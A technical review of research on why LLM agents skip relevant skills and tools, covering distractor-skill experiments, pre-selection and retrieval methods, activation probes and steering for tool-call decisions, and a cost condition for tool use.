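Missing entries are unlikely to explain most of the omissions in published tests. Shaposhnikov's runs with a required skill show that the skills were installed, but not that the model could see their descriptions, because a skill with a broken header still works when called by name. The small test with Svelte skills is better evidence that the model could see them. When the agent had to judge each skill first, it scored perfectly on the matching prompts, which would be very unlikely if the descriptions had not reached the model.

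### Why the model can't explain a missing entry

Suppose the expenses skill was only in the employee's personal folder and the agent ran in the cloud. She asks, "Why did you not use the expenses skill?" The model's context contains her request, the agent's actions and a list of skills that doesn't include the expenses skill. It would contain the same text if a setting had hidden the skill or if nobody had ever installed it. The model generates its reply from that text, so the probability of each reply is the same in all three cases. A reply that the skill may not have loaded would be correct, but only a guess. The question may also steer the model towards a wrong answer, because it implies that the skill was available.

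When part of an entry survives, the model can report that a skill has a name but no description, or that a description breaks off mid-word, but it can't tell what the missing part contained. It can also list the skills in its context, which Anthropic suggests asking it to do when a skill doesn't trigger. An agent that can read files might also open SKILL.md. But that file contains the complete description, so the agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had received all of it.

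## Why do agents use fewer skills when more are installed?

A long list of skills can push some descriptions out of the model's context, as happens in Claude Code. But agents with more skills installed also open fewer of the relevant ones when the model receives every description in full. Irrelevant descriptions seem to interfere with choosing the right skills, and they do much more harm when the model has to choose while also working on the task. Nobody has yet shown what happens inside the model to cause this.

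### Adding irrelevant skills

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu and colleagues kept the tasks and their relevant skills fixed and changed only the number of distractors, which are installed skills irrelevant to the task. They used 82 tasks from SkillsBench, with an average of 2.52 relevant skills each. The distractors were a random sample from more than 20,000 skills on a public market and were the same for every model. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) each attempted every task three times at each number of distractors.

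The harness listed the name, description and file location of every skill. Its prompt said that the model "MUST check if any skill matches the task" before running commands, so a missing reminder doesn't explain any of the results below. The table gives averages over the three models. A task counts as solved if at least one of a model's three attempts passed.

| Distractors | Loaded-skill recall | Zero-load rate | Tasks solved |
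|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Recall fell for every model: from 79.6% to 20.9% for GLM-5, 78.8% to 40.5% for Kimi, and 62.3% to 21.5% for MiniMax. It also fell from 91.9% to 38.0% on tasks with only one relevant skill, so the difficulty of assembling several skills can't be the main cause.

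Task success fell much less than recall, partly because the models already solved 29.3% of tasks on average without any skills. Skills added about 22 percentage points with no distractors and about 9 with 1,000, a 58% loss of benefit that is close to the 63% fall in recall. With 100 distractors, the benefit shrank by only about 10% while recall fell by 28%, which suggests that the agents didn't need many of the skills they had stopped opening.

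### Agents open nothing instead of the wrong skill

Little of the decline in recall comes from agents opening similar skills in place of the relevant ones. In an analysis of a slightly larger set of 86 tasks, the average number of skills opened per run dropped from 1.72 to 0.66. With 1,000 distractors, agents opened an irrelevant skill in only 7.2% of runs. In 3.8% of runs, the skill they opened closely resembled a relevant one they had missed, such as pdf-reader in place of pdf. Some of those cases may not be failures, since pdf-reader might do the same job.

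When agents did open skills, they mostly chose well. Even with 1,000 distractors, 76% to 89% of the skills they opened were relevant, depending on the model.

### Choosing alone and choosing while working

Perhaps the models could no longer recognise the relevant skills among a thousand others. To check, Liu and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks and the full list, but asked them only to name up to five skills that would be useful. These are the results with 1,000 distractors:

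| Model | Relevant skills opened while working | Relevant skills named when only choosing |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 20.9% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.5% | 80.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5% | 58.4% |

GLM-5 could pick out four in five of the relevant skills from a list of more than a thousand, but it opened only one in five while doing the work. The names and descriptions therefore contained enough information for it to identify most of them. An agent that has skipped a skill may well name it when a user asks which skills apply.

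Distractors also made it harder for the models to identify relevant skills when that was their only task. The models named 98.4% of the relevant skills with no distractors installed and an average of 73.9% with 1,000. This difficulty probably explains part of the decline during work. But it can't easily explain all of it, because recall fell by 46 percentage points when the models were working and by only 25 when they were just choosing skills.

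Naming a skill also takes less work than opening one. In the separate step, a model could name five skills in one short response. While doing the task, it had to print each skill's file with a shell command or send a response containing only a request for one skill. It might also have reasonably skipped a useful skill it could manage without. This may explain why the models opened only 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no distractors, despite naming nearly all of them. But the work of opening a skill was the same at every library size, so it doesn't explain why the gap between naming and opening grew from 25 points to 46.

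### Hiding the irrelevant descriptions

A thousand extra entries add about 36,000 tokens to the context, and this length alone might make agents use fewer skills. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the name, description and location of every distractor with placeholder text of about the same length, but left the relevant skills readable. They ran this test on ten of the tasks, with three runs per model. They separately tested prompting the agent to consider skills before starting.

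| Condition | Loaded-skill recall | Zero-load rate | Runs that opened every relevant skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 73.5% | 5.6% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 distractors | 18.6% | 62.2% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 distractors, masked | 63.9% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 distractors, plan-first prompt | 44.6% | 15.7% | 25.8% |

Masking recovered about four-fifths of the lost recall, although the list stayed about as long. Length therefore can't be the main cause.

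The distractors' descriptions appear to matter most. In a further test, masking only the descriptions raised recall from 18.3% to 63.3%. Masking only the names raised it to 43.7%, only the locations to 47.5%, and names and locations together to 51.7%. Each figure comes from 30 runs, one for each pairing of task and model, so the small difference between names and locations means little.

Liu and colleagues conclude that readable descriptions of distractor skills interfere with the agent's choice because they look like plausible alternative actions. They point out that the descriptions still reduced recall when the distractors' names and locations were hidden, so the agent had no direct way to open those skills.

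A simpler possible explanation is that masking made the relevant skills conspicuous. Two or three readable entries stand out in a list of a thousand placeholders. They would also stand out if only the other entries' names or locations were hidden, which fits the finding that every kind of masking raised recall considerably. The study did not include a useful control, a list filled with a thousand readable entries unrelated to skills, such as weather reports. If recall stayed high with that list, it would suggest that distractors do harm because they describe possible actions, but if recall fell, conspicuousness would be the better explanation. Under either explanation, the content of the list matters more than its length.

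### Telling the agent to plan first

The plan-first prompt left all the descriptions readable and added an instruction, just before the task, to consider skills before starting. With this prompt, agents opened at least one skill in a larger share of runs than under masking. But they opened every relevant skill in only about a quarter of runs, compared with half under masking.

This prompt produced the cruise-control run in which GLM-5 opened only one of the three skills it had planned to use. But the agents missed relevant skills mostly at the planning stage. On average, their first responses named only 39.9% of the relevant skills. The agents then opened 44.6%, slightly more than planned, because they sometimes opened skills that weren't in the plan. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 had to build a chart with the D3 software library. Its plan was to explore the data, set up a folder, download D3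 and draw the chart, and mentioned no skill. It never opened the d3-visualization skill, and the run failed.

When the same models only had to choose skills, they named 70.6% of the relevant ones on these ten tasks. They saw nearly the same text as under the plan-first prompt, which differed mainly in also asking them to solve the task. Liu and colleagues call this instruction interference, meaning that choosing skills and starting the task compete within one response.

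The researchers suggest that during the work, each description may act as a small conditional instruction, "load this skill if this situation arises", so the model has to monitor a thousand of them while doing the task. When the model only has to choose a skill, it just compares the descriptions with the request. This would fit the results, but the researchers present it as an interpretation of behaviour and didn't examine the models' activations. Other causes would fit as well. For example, models trained on many command-line tasks may strongly tend to begin with commands, whatever skills are listed.

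The ten tasks are also a narrow basis for an explanation. Each accounts for a tenth of the result, and distractors lowered recall more on these tasks than on the full set, where recall was 27.4% with 1,000 distractors.

### Other models and harnesses

Proprietary models showed a similar decline on a subset of 37 tasks. With 1,000 distractors, recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Claude still solved 62.2% of the tasks, down from 64.9%. Liu and colleagues treat these runs as a consistency check because their budget didn't cover the full set of conditions.

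Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *SKILL-USE*. They installed one relevant skill in Claude Code, alone or with enough random distractors to bring the total to 10, 20 or 30. In most failures, as in the larger study, the agent opened no skill at all. It rarely opened a wrong one, and the wrong ones it did open, such as test-driven-development or software-architecture, usually had broad descriptions that overlapped with those of other skills.

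The two studies differ on how many skills it takes to cause a clear drop. Han and colleagues saw one by ten skills and little change from there to 30. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, the first ten distractors lowered recall by only about 5 points, the next 90 by another 15, and the next 900 by another 26. Claude Code's limit on the length of its skill list probably doesn't explain the early drop, because ten descriptions of ordinary length would fit. The studies used different tasks, models and harnesses, so there is no good basis yet for naming a safe number of skills.

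The harness alone can greatly change how often a model opens a relevant skill. In their main test, Han and colleagues ran eight models in both Claude Code and Codex. GLM-5.1 opened the relevant skill in 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 71% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 opened it in about 97% in both. Some newer models evidently open relevant skills much more reliably than the models in the larger study did, but their performance with a thousand distractors is unknown.

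A few closely related extra skills may do as much harm as many unrelated ones. Liu, Ji and colleagues searched for skills related to each task and added enough to bring the total to five. With these installed, Claude Opus 4.6 opened all the purpose-written skills less often, and its pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%. Qwen's pass rate rose slightly, from 31.6% to 33.7%. Still, someone with five overlapping skills for handling receipts may have more trouble than someone with a few dozen skills for unrelated jobs.

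### Narrowing the list before the work starts

Since models choose better when choosing is all they have to do, the harness can make selection a separate step and show the working agent only the result. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, each of which passed on no more than five skills:

- **Selection by a model.** A language model reads the full list of names and descriptions and names the useful skills.
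- **Retrieval.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software compares the task with every skill's name and description and passes on the five closest.
- **Both.** A language model writes several short search queries, one for each capability the task seems to need. Retrieval collects up to 100 candidates, and the language model makes the final choice.

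With 1,000 distractors, all three did much better than showing the agent the full list:

| | Full list | Model | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant skills shown, out of 2.52 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| Loaded-skill recall | 27.4% | 62.0% | 58.6% | 67.1% |
| Zero-load rate | 51.6% | 9.8% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Tasks solved | 38.6% | 51.6% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Tokens per run | 1,966,000 | 547,000 | 503,000 | 554,000 |
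| Median delay before work | none | 19 s | not measured | 41 s |

The agents opened more than twice as many relevant skills even though selection had hidden between a fifth and a third of them. Hiding relevant skills is the main risk of this approach, because an agent can't open a hidden skill even if the need for it becomes obvious halfway through the task.

A separate selector saves many tokens because it reads the 36,000-token list once, while the working agent processes the full list again on every turn. The full list added nearly 1.5 million tokens to an average run, so the agent must have processed it about 40 times. The selector does make the user wait before any work begins. The researchers measured the 19- and 41-second delays at different times, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

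With 10,000 distractors, the full list was too long for a model to select from on its own. With retrieval, recall was 48.5% and agents solved 41.5% of tasks, while the combined method raised these figures to 55.2% and 50.4%. Of the relevant skills, about 92% were in the combined method's candidate pool, 72% remained after the model's final selection, and the working agent opened 55%. Agents left some relevant skills unopened even when shown five skills or fewer.

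For small libraries, a separate selection step brings no clear benefit. With ten distractors, agents solved 54.3% of tasks with the full list and between 48.0% and 53.7% with the three selection methods. Some of this variation is chance, since success ranged from 51.6% to 54.9% even with no distractors, when all the methods showed the agents almost the same skills. Compared with that range, the gain of 13 or 14 points from the better methods at 1,000 distractors is convincing. The gain of 5.5 points from selection by a model at 100 distractors is less certain, though recall rose from 53.3% to 73.0%. Liu and colleagues recommend a separate selection step from around a hundred skills, and the combined method for thousands.

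### Searching the full instructions

An agent has to choose skills by their names and descriptions, but selection software can read each skill in full. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the full text helps, using 75 SkillsBench tasks and about 80,000 skills. Three existing retrieval systems ranked a relevant skill first for 56% to 68% of tasks when they searched the full text, and for 19% to 25% when they searched only names and descriptions.

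In this collection, the median description had 21 words and the median body had 704. When a language model rewrote the relevant skills' descriptions using the full text, the systems tested recovered much of the loss but stayed 7 to 21 points behind a search of the full text. Better descriptions would help, but they can't include everything that distinguishes one skill from thousands of others.

Liu, Ji and colleagues found that searching the full text made much less difference in their collection of about 34,000 skills. They let Claude write its own search queries, inspect the results and search again. Its top five results contained 63.5% of the purpose-written skills when it searched names and descriptions, and 65.5% when it could also search the full text. A single automatic search of names and descriptions found only 47.0%. An agent that can rephrase its query may make up for thin descriptions,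 although the two studies also scored their results differently.

Both tests probably overstate how well full-text search works. Liu, Ji and colleagues point out that SkillsBench's creators wrote skills that nearly spell out the solution to a particular task. The text of such a skill is likely to have more in common with the task than the text of a general-purpose skill would.

Better retrieval also helps agents finish tasks. Zheng and colleagues trained a small retrieval system and tested it with four models in Claude Code. The agents passed 14.9% of runs with no skills, 27.6% with the one skill that the system ranked first, and 32.7% with all the right skills. One retrieved skill therefore gave about 71% of the improvement that all the right skills gave, and the median search took half a second. Showing ten retrieved skills instead of one raised the pass rate only to 27.8%.

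When a task needs several skills, ranking them one at a time can produce a redundant list. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Skill Is Not Document* that two skills can each be relevant but redundant together, depending on the request. For the Zurich expense claim, a short list might contain four skills that read receipts and none that covers the company's rules. This may be one reason why agents solved fewer tasks with retrieval than with selection by a model, even though retrieval showed them slightly more relevant skills.

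### Choosing again during the work

A selection made at the start can't account for what the agent discovers later. The employee's agent might not learn that it needs a skill for foreign expenses until it reads the third receipt. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GAVEL, a system that can choose a skill partway through a run without putting a list of skills in the context. GAVEL compares the working model's activations with activations stored for each skill, then has the same model assess the best few candidates in full.

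GAVEL was tested on 372 simulated runs, each marked at the point where the agent began to need a skill. It chose correctly more often than the best alternative, by 8.6 to 21.9 percentage points depending on how the need arose. Ordinary retrieval did better when it searched with only the latest message than with the whole conversation, presumably because earlier topics skewed the results.

Chen and colleagues also ran live agents on the tasks from *SKILL-USE*. Qwen3-32B opened the right skill in 1.1% of tasks when it had to choose from a list in its context. With GAVEL, the harness loaded the right skill in 90.9%. But two conventional retrieval systems loaded it in 80.0% and 89.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from taking the decision away from the model. The retrieval systems load a skill in every run, which doesn't lower their scores on a benchmark where every task needs one. In ordinary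 use, they would also load skills for requests that don't need any.

### Retrieval for tools

Long lists of tools create a similar problem, and developers have tried similar remedies. Liu and colleagues mention RAG-MCP (2025), which retrieves tools for a request to keep the prompt short, and ToolScope (2025), which merges overlapping tools and filters out those that don't suit the context. Anthropic's tool search lets Claude load tool definitions on demand. Even when the list is shorter, tools' names and descriptions can still bias a model's choice between two equivalent tools.

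After retrieval, the model can call a tool immediately, but it must still decide to open a skill. In the experiments with 1,000 distractors, agents left roughly a fifth of the relevant skills unopened even after the selection step had shortlisted them.

A harness could insert the full text of the selected skills, so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to open them. Han and colleagues compared this with showing only descriptions in Codex, using the same tasks and models. Inserting the full text made agents more likely to use the skill, especially models that seldom opened it on their own, but made little difference to how well they followed it once they used it. However, if the harness selects the wrong skill, inserting the full text fills the context with irrelevant instructions, whereas an agent that sees only a description can still leave the skill closed.

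## Do models register that they need a tool and still not call it?

Agents left roughly a fifth of the relevant skills unopened even after a separate step had shortlisted them. Perhaps a model can register that it needs a skill or tool and still not use it. Researchers have tested this idea with tools, mostly in small models with public weights, by comparing what they can decode from a model's activations with what the model does next. They can often decode whether the model needs a tool, but the model's calls match its needs much less well. It's uncertain whether the model recognises the need in any stronger sense than having this information in its activations.

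### Measuring need separately for each model

Whether a request needs a tool depends partly on the model. A large model may reliably multiply two three-digit numbers that a small one gets wrong, so only the small one needs a calculator. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore test each model without tools first:

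1. The model answers a question ten times with no tools. The software samples from the token probabilities, so the answers can differ.
2. If all ten answers are correct, the researchers count a tool as unnecessary for that model and question. If even one is wrong, they count it as necessary.
3. The model gets the same question with a tool available. This time the software always picks the most probable token, and the researchers record whether the model calls the tool.

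They used 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions, from a test called TruthfulQA, with a search tool. The arithmetic ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and chains of up to 39 terms. The four models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. These are the results for arithmetic, as shares of all 4,000 problems:

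| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% | 54.0% |

The mismatch rate includes both needed calls that the model didn't make and unneeded calls that it made. It ranged from 30.8% to 41.8% on the factual questions.

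Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator for 2,085 problems and didn't call it on 1,559 of them, which is 39.0% of all problems. It called the calculator less often when it needed it (25% of those problems) than when it didn't (31%). The other three models called the calculator more often when they needed it, though for Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 26% against 14%.

The counts also show that tool calls followed need only loosely. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, never calling a tool would have given the model a lower mismatch rate than its actual one, because the only mismatches would have been the questions where it needed a tool.

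Qwen3-8B mostly made unneeded calls on arithmetic, but on the factual questions it more often skipped needed ones, so a fixed bias for or against tools does not explain these results.

### One failure in ten

Under this strict threshold, a problem counts as needing a tool if the model gets it wrong even once in ten attempts. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one error in those ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but if it then answers directly, it will probably be right. Some of the "needed" calls that models skipped would therefore have made no difference, and the mismatch rates don't show how often skipping one led to a wrong answer.

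Cheng and colleagues checked how much their settings mattered. With five attempts instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool fell from 32.0% to 26.2%, and with fifteen it rose to 34.7%. Raising or lowering the randomness of sampling changed the share by only a percentage point or two. But they still counted a problem as needing a tool after a single failure, so these checks don't show how the share would change if a model had to fail, say, three times in ten.

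The definition also leaves out whether the tool would help. A calculator will almost certainly fix an arithmetic error, but a web search about a common misconception may return the misconception. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, has a stricter criterion. It gives its reward for necessary tool use only on questions that models can answer correctly with tools but rarely without them. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) also separates a model's need for a tool from the tool's usefulness, and finds that models often misjudge both.

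### One probe for need and one for the call

Cheng and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes to test whether the models' activations contained information about need. One set predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether it would call it. They trained a separate probe at every layer for each of the last 20 tokens of the question, and tested the probes on the held-out 30% of questions.

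Probe scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance and 0.5 or more is regarded as good to strong. On arithmetic, the probes for tool need scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers of most models. Fewer positions reached that level on the factual questions. The probes for the tool call scored at least 0.4 almost everywhere. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses similar probes to study decisions that a model has encoded before its visible reasoning.

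Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. If w_n is the direction for need and w_c the direction for the call, the cosine of the angle between them is:

cos(w_n, w_c) = (w_n · w_c) / (|w_n| |w_c|)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, so moving the activations along the need direction doesn't change the call probe's score. Cheng and colleagues found moderate cosines in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. The cosines were close to 0 in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model determines its next token. They think this is why information about need doesn't lead to a call.

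The angle between the probes is weak evidence for that conclusion. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so a cosine near 0 is expected unless something aligns the probes. The labels did little to align them, since the correlation between needing the tool and calling it, calculated from the published counts, was only between about −0.07 and 0.23. Probes trained on two nearly unrelated sets of labels tend to point in different directions, so the angle partly reflects the mismatch it is supposed to explain.

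Sampling noise adds to the problem. On the factual questions, each probe fitted several thousand weights to about 570 training examples, so many different directions would have fitted almost equally well. Even if two directions are truly orthogonal, their scores can rise and fall together across real questions, because a model's activation values are correlated with one another.

### Tracing the errors

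Cheng and colleagues also traced how Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B handled individual questions in two stages, first assessing whether a tool was needed and then acting on that assessment. They treated the need probe's output at the last token and last layer as the model's internal assessment. The first stage failed if the probe was wrong about the need, and the second failed if the probe was right but the model's action didn't match it. Second-stage failures were by far the largest group for both models on both tests, and the researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

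The method makes this result likely. The researchers trained the probe to predict the true need for a tool, so an accurate probe places few errors in the first stage and the rest in the second. That would happen even if the model never assessed its need and the probe only picked up features of the question that correlate with difficulty.

Many of the mismatches occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, and they weren't concentrated at intermediate values. This suggests that borderline cases don't explain them. However, the output measures how clearly the probe separates the questions, which may have little to do with how certain the model is.

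### Letting the probe decide

If a model's activations contain better information about whether it needs a tool than its calls reflect, software can use that information directly. In probe-guided decoding, the software reads the need probe before the model's first token. If the probe predicts a need, the software forces the token that opens a tool call. Otherwise, it blocks that token. The table shows mismatch rates on questions that Cheng and colleagues held out of the probe's training. The last column, calculated from their counts for the full tests, shows roughly what the mismatch rate would be if the model never called a tool.

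| Model and test | Model decides | Probe decides | No calls at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.49% | 19.92% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.66% | 15.85% | 27.9% |

The largest improvement, for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, is the least informative about missing calls because that model's main error was using the calculator when it didn't need to. Removing the calculator would have achieved most of the reduction in errors. The result for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic is more impressive because that model mostly skipped calls it needed, so blocking calls would not have helped.

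Since the software always follows the probe, the remaining mismatch rate is the probe's error rate. For Qwen3-8B, the probe was wrong on about one factual question in five, so tracing errors is less reliable there than on arithmetic. The mismatch rates also don't measure whether more of the final answers were correct.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, did measure whether answers were correct. They tested six models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as calculation, looking up facts and tracing what a program does. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Given a random task that needed a tool and a random task that didn't, their probes gave the first a higher score 89% to 96% of the time.

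The probe then chooses the first sentence of the model's response, which states either that the model needs a tool or that it doesn't. The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite. With Qwen3-4B, this cut tool calls by 38% while accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%. Most of the models tested made too many calls by default, so the reduction is mainly evidence about unnecessary tool use.

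The tasks that required a chain of three steps are more informative about omission. Both models were evidently able to use the tools on these tasks but often didn't. Llama-3.3-70B solved 62.4% by default and 80.3% with the added sentence, while its tool calls rose by 82%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 40.2% to 60.2%. The probe's predictions may not have contributed much to these gains, because accuracy was almost as high at the lowest threshold, where the system would have told the model to use a tool on all but the tasks that looked easiest. An ordinary instruction that tool use was mandatory raised the larger model's accuracy to 77.8%.

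### What the probe may be reading

Like any probe, a need probe may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the label. For example, a probe that predicts whether the expenses agent needs the currency tool could succeed by detecting "CHF" on a receipt, which doesn't indicate what the model can do without the tool.

Arithmetic problems contain many such clues, because long expressions and large numbers are harder for every small model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why their probes did better on arithmetic than on factual questions, whose difficulty is hard to judge from their wording. It would be useful to compare the probes with a classifier given only features of each problem's text, such as the number of digits and the operations. If the classifier predicted need as well as the probes did, there would be no reason to attribute self-knowledge to the model.

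In a related check on Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, using the benchmark's difficulty levels, and used it to control the model in the same way. At one setting, the model reached 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task under the need probe, and 82.2% with 0.469 under the difficulty probe. Labels based on the model's own failures therefore helped a little, but difficulty alone accounted for most of the performance. The researchers accept that their results don't rule out surface cues.

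Their probes also worked on kinds of task left out of training, so the probes hadn't just memorised particular task formats. But on real search questions, a probe trained on the benchmark ranked a random pair correctly only 67% to 80% of the time. Even probes trained on the search questions themselves did so only 64% to 84% of the time.

*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer warning that a probe can score almost perfectly on a model that can't call tools at all. The researchers trained probes to separate requests that call for a tool from requests that don't. The probes ranked pairs correctly more than 99.8% of the time in all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested, but the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, never produced a valid tool call, even with steering.

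*ASA* also defines need differently. Its labels depend on the kind of request and are the same for every model. The two groups come from filtering public collections of questions and instructions, so differences in topic or phrasing between the groups could easily account for much of the probes' success.

### Steering the model towards a call

Steering can test whether a direction in the activations affects whether a model calls a tool. Cheng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B along the direction from the call probe, on questions where the model had made the wrong choice. In Llama, this produced at least 98% of the missing calls and stopped at least 99% of the unneeded ones. It was nearly as effective in Qwen, except that it produced only 66.2% of the missing calls on factual questions. They tried several steering strengths and don't report a comparison with random directions.

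They did not steer activations along the need direction because, they argue, no output faithfully shows a model's internal assessment, so they would have nothing to measure. They describe the evidence from the need probe as correlational. But they could measure how often the model calls the tool. If pushing the activations towards "need" left that rate unchanged, that would be good evidence for a gap between registering a need and acting on it. If calls became more frequent, the two would be connected.

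Wang and colleagues ran a close version of this experiment. They took the difference between a model's average activations on requests that call for a tool and on other requests, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding it at layer 18 raised the probability of the marker that opens a tool call by about 5 percentage points. Subtracting it lowered the probability by about the same amount, and a random direction had almost no effect. At least in this model, information about the kind of request can influence whether the model calls a tool.

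*ASA* builds a controller on this result. It first classifies the request as mathematics, code, search or translation. A probe for that category then estimates whether a tool is appropriate, and the controller changes the activations h once, before the model generates anything:

h′ = h + g · α · v

Here v combines the category's direction with the general direction, and α sets the strength. The gate g is 1 if the probe confidently predicts that the request needs a tool, −1 if it confidently predicts that the request doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

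| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Called when a tool was needed | Called when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| *ASA* | 35.4% | 5.2% |
| *ASA* without the gate | 36.5% | 50.0% |
| Random direction | 10.4% | 8.3% |

The F1 score, which combines the share of needed calls the model made with the share of its calls that were needed, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. It is evidently the gate that distinguishes requests that need a tool from those that don't, since without it the steering produced even more calls when no tool was needed.

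Even with *ASA*, the model made no call on nearly two-thirds of the requests that needed one. Its calls also became less accurate, and the share with a valid tool name fell from 96% to 74%.

### Asking the model whether it needs a tool

Asking a model whether it needs a tool is simpler than probing it. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues had each model answer "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary before dealing with the original question. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the answers scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, much lower than the probes. On the factual questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly below 0, and Llama-3.1-8B had no score because it answered "no" every time.

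Asking also changed whether the models called the tool, on 18% to 49% of questions depending on the model and test. The models mostly acted in line with the answer they had just given, presumably because it was now in the context. Llama-3.1-8B called the search tool on 220 factual questions in the ordinary test, but when asked first, it answered "no" for all of them and never called the tool. So when a model acts in line with its answer, that isn't evidence that the answer describes how it behaves when it isn't asked.

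The comparison with the probes is somewhat unfair to the models. The probes could learn the cutoff of one failure in ten from hundreds or thousands of labelled training examples, while the models had to guess what "necessary" meant.

Sun and colleagues got more useful results from the same kind of question. They asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve a task without tools, but they used the probability it gave to "No" instead of the word it produced, and set the cutoff themselves. With about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for their probe. The probabilities behind a model's answer may therefore contain useful information that is lost in a plain yes or no.

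### Larger models

Cheng and colleagues repeated the probing on Llama-3.1-70B. On arithmetic, the need probe scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the positions they tested, and the call probe did so at 99%. On the factual questions, the shares were 40% and 90%. At the last token and last layer, the cosine between the two probes' directions was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on the factual questions. The pattern found in the smaller models therefore holds at 70 billion parameters, although the same doubts about the cosine apply. They didn't repeat the error tracing, so these results don't show how often the larger model skips a call it needs.

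The evidence for the most capable current agents is behavioural. GLM-5 named four-fifths of the relevant skills when it only had to choose skills, but opened only one-fifth of the relevant ones while working. This looks like a gap between registering that a skill is needed and using it, but the two figures come from different prompts, and nobody examined the model's activations while it worked.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) looks at the opposite mistake, in which agents act although their tools have not returned the supporting evidence. An agent running DeepSeek did this in 23 of 43 cases without a warning and in 21 when the prompt warned that support was missing. An agent running GLM did it in 20 cases with or without the warning. Because the warning was written in the prompt, no probe is needed to establish that this information was available to the models.

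### A tendency to call that the request suppresses

The idea of a knowing-doing gap assumes that a model first assesses whether it needs a tool and then fails to act on the result. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) proposes instead that the text the harness puts around a request creates a general tendency to call tools, which the meaning of the request then suppresses to varying degrees. The paper traces this to a localised direction in the activations that carries over between tools, subjects and phrasings.

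The model might then skip the calculator because the problem resembles requests that people usually want answered directly, without assessing whether it can do the arithmetic itself. This would explain why calls can be easy to predict from the activations yet have little to do with whether the model needs the tool.

Two other results fit this account. Qwen2.5-1.5B made no tool calls when Wang and colleagues removed the system prompt, and GLM-5.1 opened the relevant skill more than twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code. Both suggest that the surrounding text or software strongly affects how readily a model calls a tool. But neither rules out that there is also a knowing-doing gap, since a model could register that it needs a tool and still have too weak a tendency to call it.

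## When is it right to leave a skill or tool unused?

An agent is right to leave a skill or tool unused when using it would probably do more harm than good, or too little good to justify the tokens and time. Such cases are common. When researchers ran the same tasks with and without skills, the skills made no difference to most outcomes and turned some successes into failures.

### Gain, harm and cost

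Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a condition for calling a tool that works equally well for opening a skill. The expected gain has to exceed the expected harm plus the cost:

V × P(helps) > V × P(harms) + C

V is the value of a correct result. P(helps) is the probability that the agent would succeed with the skill and fail without it, and P(harms) is the probability of the reverse. C is the extra tokens and time that using the skill takes.

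Suppose, using invented numbers, that each rejected expense claim costs the company €20 in staff time and that opening the expenses skill costs €0.50 in tokens and waiting.

| | Claim with Swiss receipts | Claim for one domestic train ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the skill helps | 30% | 3% |
| Chance that the skill harms | 4% | 2% |
| Expected gain | €6.00 | €0.60 |
| Expected harm | €0.80 | €0.40 |
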